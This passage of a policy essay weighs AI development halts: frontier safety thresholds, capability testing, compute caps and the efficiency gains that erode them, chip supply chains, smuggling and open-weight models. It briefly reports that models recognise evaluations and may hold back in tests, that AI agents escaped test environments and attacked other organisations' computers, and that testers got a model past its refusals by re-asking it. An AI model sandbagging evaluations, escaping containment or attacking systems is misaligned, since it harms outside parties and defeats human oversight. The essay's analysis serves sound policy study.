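### Tests for dangerous abilities

The companies that build frontier models have set another kind of threshold for themselves. In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, chooses tests that should give warning of it, and lists the safeguards it must have once a model passes them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level it also needs them during development,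 and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. For self-improvement, "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and one sign of it would be a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

OpenAI had thus written a halt at a capability threshold into its own policy. SB 53 gives such policies some legal force because it requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

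Since 2025, several models have reached these thresholds or come so close that their developers could not tell whether they had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology that July, and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. In both cases it said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. All three models went on sale. The companies were right to be cautious, but failing to rule out a capability is not the same as measuring it, and a rival ordered to halt on those grounds would surely go to court.

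Thresholds for AI research have been even harder to apply. One of Anthropic's was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped rule out this ability, and Anthropic relied partly on asking its own staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

Companies have also changed what they commit to do when a model crosses a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A government could write its own thresholds into law and refuse to move them, but it would still depend on the tests to determine whether a model had crossed one.

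A test shows what a model did under the conditions the testers tried, and a better-equipped user may get more out of it. Finding out the most that a model can do is called elicitation. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of server on 1% of attempts. Testers who let it try ten times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of getting in. People also keep finding cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it better tools, so a model that passes a safety test may not be safe six months later.

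Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Volkswagen evaded emissions limits by programming diesel cars to recognise an official test and run cleanly until it was over. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might learn to hold back in tests without its developer intending it.

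Even a perfect test would usually come too late for a halt. By the time a model exists to test, the developer has paid for training and wants a return on it, and a thief can copy the parameters. Before training ends, developers can test the partly trained model or extrapolate from smaller ones, and the Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a company contests its classification. But forecasting has a poor record for the abilities that matter most.

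Outsiders also need the developer's help to run the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation, according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR employee later told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. In September 2026 California passed two laws to set standards for AI auditors and keep a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A panel advising the governor has since suggested that officials, instead of companies, might assign auditors to models. Europe has made less progress on common tests. By October 2026 the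 Commission had not asked the standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date.

### Prohibited behaviours and uses

A government could prohibit particular things that an AI system does, or that people do with it, instead of limiting what the system can do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* takes this approach. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 200 politicians, scientists and others signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. They left the choice of lines open but suggested candidates such as AI that copies itself without permission, AI that designs biological weapons, and AI control of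 nuclear weapons. Days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI. An agreement by the deadline now looks very unlikely.

Some of these lines are easy to state. The United States and China have agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But a company can comply with that rule while building the most capable model in the world, so the rule does nothing to halt development. A ban on self-improvement would help halt development if someone could define self-improvement.

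In November 2026, a California advisory panel's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the target as a model that can design its own successor "without human input", while CalMatters describes limits on using AI to design AI. If the law banned only design without human input, a company could comply by having an employee approve every design, which might hardly slow the process. A ban on using AI to design AI would outlaw ordinary practice at every leading developer, where AI already writes code, produces training data and rates other models' answers.

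One compromise is to measure how much AI research is done by AI and set the limit somewhere below 100%. As a first step, the panel recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could count that, but they would struggle to distinguish a chip that helps an employee design a new model from one that helps a customer fix a website. A ban on AI that copies itself is easier to define, but testers can only report that a model has not done it yet.

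A government could also wait for actual harm, which is a reliable sign of danger. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, yet SB 53 may not have required a report on them. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The panel's proposed emergency power would apply a little earlier, letting officials shut down a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The panel's recommendations are not binding, and the state does not yet have this power.

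### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst dangers come from a combination of features. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reads the letters of AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can take many-step actions in the real world without much oversight, or if someone could easily adapt it to do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 was general but neither autonomous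 nor at expert level.

The rules get stricter as a system has more of these features. In the table below, a safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
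| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus controls such as a permanent off switch |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system with all three features is therefore not banned outright. Aguirre expects companies to avoid it because, until they could show that it was controllable, they would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. Systems that exceed either of two caps are banned outright, and only an international agreement could lift the caps. The first cap is 10²⁷ FLOP for training. The second is 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a finished system, which is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips at full capacity. Aguirre also counts the compute used to train a distilled model's larger parent, which closes the gap in the Commission's rules.

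The definition has an advantage over compute alone because it would permit a brilliant chemistry program or a chatbot that cannot act. But each of its three features comes in degrees, so the sorites problem applies to all of them. The features also tend to occur together. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a general, highly capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. He already counted o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as strong in intelligence. Agents that can break out of a test environment and attack outside companies are presumably strong in autonomy too, so the leading models of late 2026 probably belong in the fourth row of his table. Governments that adopted the scheme now would have to start by applying it to products that people already use.

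The caps also allow a lot of computation. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a model with 100 billion parameters could in theory produce 500 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Aguirre intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and concedes that unless they are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption.

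### Easy to check, or close to the danger

Compute is easy to count because training a model to forecast rain uses much the same operations as training one to design a virus. A model's danger depends on what it has learnt, who can use it and how well everyone else can defend themselves, none of which can be metered in a data centre. The more directly a rule measures these things, the more it relies on testers' judgement and the developer's cooperation. A limit on log-perplexity would fall between a limit on compute and a limit on danger, since developers can forecast a model's score reasonably well but outsiders need access to the model to check it.

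How much a poor measure matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Under the AI Act or SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, so legislators could accept a crude number. Under a halt, the same mistake could cost the developer billions of dollars and deprive everyone else of a useful product, while a dangerous model just below the threshold would go ahead. Companies' tolerance of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as reporting thresholds is therefore weak evidence that they would accept similar numbers as limits.

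*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using both kinds of measure. Compute would trigger a pause, because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. Regulators would use tests of general ability to update the compute limit, which they could lower whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous record. They would also need a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

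This seems the most workable of the arrangements, but regulators would learn that the limit was too high only after someone had built a dangerous model within it. Being one model late may be tolerable if danger grows gradually, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about hidden thresholds, that model could already have crossed one.

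## How quickly does a fixed limit stop working?

Under a fixed cap on training compute, AI capability keeps rising as algorithms and data improve. A few years after governments set the cap, developers may be able to reach a capability within it that was previously out of reach.

The simplest way to model this is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the training compute that a capability needs today, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, and C(t) is the compute that the same capability needs after t years. A cap L stops working for that capability once C(t) has fallen to L, which takes

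t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln g

years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt. Developers then need a fiftyfold saving. They get it after about 3.6 years if g is 3, after 1.7 years if g is 10, and in just under a year if g is 60. Making the cap ten times stricter adds 2.1 years at g = 3 but less than seven months at g = 60.

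The formula assumes that g is constant. A halt might lower g, since companies would have less reason to pay for research they could not use at full scale. The formula also needs a value for C₀, which nobody knows for a capability that no model has yet.

A cap on training compute slows progress while it lasts, even if it eventually fails. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at a factor of five a year since 2020. If g, the yearly gain in efficiency, is a factor of 3, then compute and efficiency together have grown by a factor of 15 a year, and a cap would leave only the factor of 3. Measured in orders of magnitude, that removes about 60% of the growth. If g is 10, it removes about 40%.

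### Where the estimates of g come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 based on falling prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price estimate concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

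Ho has since sharply criticized the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. The statistical model also left out everything developers do after pretraining, and it assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is plainly false and could have made the estimate much too high or much too low.

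Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of the data was nearly 60. The factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

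These figures include gains from later training and from learning from other models, but mostly leave out the compute used for either. This makes newer models look more efficient than they are, as one of Scher's examples shows. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of that model's training compute. But it reasoned at such length that it cost more to run, so part of the compute saved in training went into running the model instead.

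Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency improves 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute. Ho is not very confident in this estimate. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ about a millionfold in efficiency, and their algorithms do not look different enough to explain the gap. Better training data probably accounts for much of it.

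The newest estimate supports the point about data but gives a far lower overall rate of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models on combinations of each year's public model-building recipe and public training data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved compute efficiency by only 1.57 times a year. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the cap in the example, and the tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

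| Estimate | What it counts | g | Years until the example cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of very small models with public methods and data | 1.57 | 8.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 3.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, judged by benchmark scores | 6 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including later stages | 10 | 1.7 |
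| Scher | Catching up with scores that earlier models had reached | 16 to 60 | 1.4 to 1.0 |

Which row applies depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. If someone has, Scher's catch-up rate applies, because other developers know the model is possible, may learn how it was built and can perhaps train on its output. If the halt began before anyone built it, there is no model to copy, and progress would depend on new discoveries. Those probably come more slowly, though Scher cautions that the rate at the frontier is much harder to measure.

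### Gains that appear only at large scale

A cap might also lower g directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains by removing improvements from small models one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even with generous allowances for those they could not test, the total stayed below 100, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000.

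Most of the missing gain seems to come from two improvements that help more in larger training runs. The bigger one was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. The other improvement was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

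If they are right, some of the measured g came from the growth of training runs, and a cap that stopped that growth would also stop that part of g. The evidence is suggestive at best, because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters and they extrapolated the results across several orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

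A cap of 10²⁴ would also come too late to block the gains they describe. It is nearly 80 times the compute level they use for 2023, so developers under the cap could still get the full benefit of the Transformer and would lose only future improvements that need even larger runs to be useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly predicts that limits on chip exports will slow AI progress without preventing it.

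### How much compute does a discovery take?

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also works at MIRI, tried to find out how much compute it takes to find them. Barnett listed 36 pretraining techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for every model trained in the paper's experiments, and noted the hardware's speed. Some papers gave too little detail for one or both figures.

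The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, 25,000 times less than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model, although the tests can require many chips.

Barnett then asked which techniques researchers could still have developed under various caps. Limiting them to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, and so would limiting them to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This finding is inconvenient for MIRI's staff, whose draft treaty relies on a compute cap, but it supports the treaty's restrictions on research.

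If all the techniques were equally valuable and their gains multiplied, losing half of them would reduce g to its square root, from 10 to about 3.2, and the cap in the example would last 3.4 years instead of 1.7. But to achieve that, governments would have to limit every AI researcher in the world to eight chips. The techniques are also far from equally valuable, and the Transformer, probably the most valuable, could easily have been developed under that limit.

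The study leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and anything that closed labs kept secret, so it probably understates how much compute discoveries take. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Among techniques that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research.

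### Capability that a training cap misses

Besides using efficiency gains to do more within the cap, developers can add capability in ways that a cap on training doesn't count. The most familiar is to let a finished model reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that ten times as much run-time compute has about the same effect as five times as much pretraining compute. By that rule, closing the fiftyfold gap in the example would take about 270 times the usual run-time compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual amount might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷.

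Paying 270 times as much for every answer would make no sense for most purposes. Longer reasoning also helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. With many methods, more reasoning eventually stops helping, though Ord notes that developers have been raising that limit quickly. These constraints would keep most users of a capped model from getting the performance of a much larger one. They offer less protection against someone who needs to solve only one hard problem, such as how to break into a particular network.

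Ord considers a lower training threshold for models that have learnt to reason at length, though this would make the rule more complicated. Counting run-time compute as well would be even harder, because whether a model was legal would depend on how people used it.

Another route is distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Under a worldwide cap, developers could still distil the strongest models from before the halt. That might let capped models match the old frontier quickly, but copying a model is not by itself a way to surpass it.

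Distillation and longer reasoning may be more powerful together. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched many moves ahead to improve on its first choice, then trained its network to pick the better move without searching. It repeated this process many times, and each round gave the next search a better starting point. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, with long reasoning in place of the search. But in Go the rules determine who has won, and many other tasks have no such reliable check.

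Spreading one training run over many sites doesn't reduce the total compute it uses, so the same legal limit still applies. But breaches become harder to notice, because each site may look like a small project that the rules allow. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this matters especially for reinforcement learning, the usual way to teach models to reason, because the machines need to exchange updates less often. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments could respond by limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters, or by having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Either measure would extend surveillance to more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

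### Lowering the cap and restricting research

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, governments can keep up by dividing the cap by g each year. With g at 3, a cap of 10²⁴ would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. With g at 10, it would fall to 10¹⁹, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could reach in about seven hours. By then the rule would cover university coursework and many hobbyists. According to Epoch AI, chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so more people could afford a run of any given size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or start by monitoring a lot of it.

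Regulators would also have to know g, and estimates of it differ so much that a schedule that is cautious under one would be reckless under another. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose updating the cap from test results, so regulators would not have to guess g, but each update would come one model late.

Restricting research targets g itself. If it cut g from 10 to 2, the cap in the example would last 5.6 years instead of 1.7. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Enforcement might require tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, and it would fail if enough of them moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which helps enforcement because a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

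The restrictions would do harm even if they worked. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually makes a medical model cheaper too, and a ban would prevent both savings. It would also give some governments power over what scientists may study and publish, and they might be slow to give that power up. The ban could not withdraw what researchers have already published.

Governments could instead cap the compute that companies use for experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than training its final models or serving customers. This is consistent with Barnett's small budgets for published techniques, because companies also use compute to test ideas that fail and to check that ideas that work in a small model still work in a large one. A cap might therefore slow the leading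 companies more than Barnett's study suggests, but it would also hold back safety research that needs the same kinds of experiment.

### If AI systems do the research

All these replies become weaker if AI can do AI research, because a cap on training still lets people run the models they already have. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could then accelerate on its own with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For this to happen in Tadepalli's model, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people do not hold up the rest of the work. Efficiency must also improve fast enough that the same chips can do the work of more and more AI researchers.

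The second condition is less clear-cut. On Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as research effort, measured in logarithms, so doubling the effort slightly more than doubles what each chip can do. Progress speeds up if this ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, nearly the same quantity that makes it hard to say how long a cap would last.

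Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training would delay the research, and a strict cap could create such a shortage. Ho leans toward thinking runaway progress won't happen, largely because of bottlenecks like this. Phil Trammell, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, says that millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data would slow runaway progress but not stop it.

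Even a moderate acceleration would make a cap fail sooner. If g began at 10 and the pace of progress (the logarithm of g) doubled every year, the cap in the example would fail after about 1.1 years instead of 1.7. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on just a few. To stop AI from improving AI, governments would have to control what capable models work on wherever someone has enough chips to run one.

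## How many actors could carry on, and what would they need?

The number of people a halt would have to restrain depends on which activity it is meant to stop. Only a few companies can build a model better than any that exists, but anyone with a good desktop computer can run a modest one. Premise 2, that progress needs few resources and many actors can make it, conflates these two activities.

The older form of the premise contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need highly enriched uranium or plutonium from large plants that are hard to hide. AI research supposedly needed only ideas and ordinary computers, as in McGinnis's garage. That was about right in 2010. Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two gaming cards in his bedroom to train the image-recognition network that started the current boom.

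### What it takes to lead

Nobody could do that at today's frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running at 40% of peak speed, one H100 chip would need 40,000 years to do that much computation, and 100,000 chips would need nearly five months. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a single run can draw more than 100 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city.

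These costs cover only the share of the chips' working life that the run uses, and someone has to build the data centre first. One data centre that Anthropic uses in Indiana cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. By comparison, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or over $30 billion in today's money.

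Developing an advanced AI model takes far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 at its peak. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model credits about 200.

### Who makes the chips

All these developers depend on a supply chain of very few companies. Chip factories build processors layer by layer, using lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor, supplies it with data. Epoch AI studied whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia by 2030 and found China well behind at every stage.

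| Stage | Who leads | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US), then Google with Broadcom (US) | Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which dates from 2022 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines | Its own advanced machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
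| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Chinese memory is two generations behind |

No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. American export controls bar China from buying the best chips and lithography machines, and some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match the restrictions, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

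Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its share might stay near 1% through 2028. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate for this year, 1% to 2% of American output.

For a halt, the absolute amount of China's output matters, however small these percentages make it look. If all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 trained models for a year at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete about 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's. In practice they will complete far fewer, because half of them have slow memory that suits running models better than training them, and Huawei's immature software wastes more of their speed. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

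Chinese developers can manage without foreign chips. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of these chips, as it claims.

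Governments that controlled the supply of new chips would still have to deal with those already sold, though most of these belong to a few owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's total.

### Smuggled and rented chips

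Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. If linked together, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks.

The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press reports, then allowed for false allegations and undetected shipments. The cases range from a student with six chips to $2.5 billion of servers that employees of the American company Supermicro allegedly diverted. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, was somewhat higher.

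Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that smugglers also supply Russia.

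Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which has mostly been legal. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects such chips to provide a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026. In November the United States began requiring a licence for chips sent to any data centre that offers Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. This is tiny by frontier standards, but in about 39 days that many chips could use up the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty allows.

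The restrictions do seem to hurt. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Running a finished model

The best evidence for premise 2 is how little hardware a trained model needs. Its parameters, or weights, are stored as a file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold the whole model in memory with room left to run it, and at roughly $40,000 each the chips cost about $320,000. Unlike someone who steals enriched uranium, a thief who copies the file gets everything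 the training produced and leaves the owner with the original, so the theft may go unnoticed.

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and its developer cannot recall it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and run it where nobody is watching. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. A long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $1.19 with this model and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

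People can also build on these models. Cursor, an American company, based its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B runs on a well-equipped home computer. It scores 20 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 47 for the best open-weight model and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

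Running or adapting a model does not by itself advance frontier capabilities, unless the model is good enough to do AI research. The supply of open models also depends on companies choosing to release them, and Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 closed.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking a new open-weight model and finding when closed models first did equally well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and November 2025's Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. UK AISI therefore put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October it was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

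Followers also spend much less. Grok 4 scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Less than seven months after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 1/86 of the training compute. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could have done that run in twelve weeks, for about $8 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The gap in cost is very large, even allowing for some caveats. Grok 4 used more compute than its score required, since GPT-5 scored slightly higher with about an eighth as much. Epoch AI marks its compute figures for both American models as speculative. The figure for Kimi K2.5 also leaves out Moonshot's experiments and whatever it learnt from other companies' models.

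Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, their lag also roughly measures how far China is behind the United States. Estimates range from almost nothing to nine months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, though The Decoder suspects the agency has a political agenda.

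Kimi K3 widened the disagreement. It ranked third in the world in July, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute agreed that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 had slipped to ninth by September as American companies released new models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still put the gap at about 3%, but a month later Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

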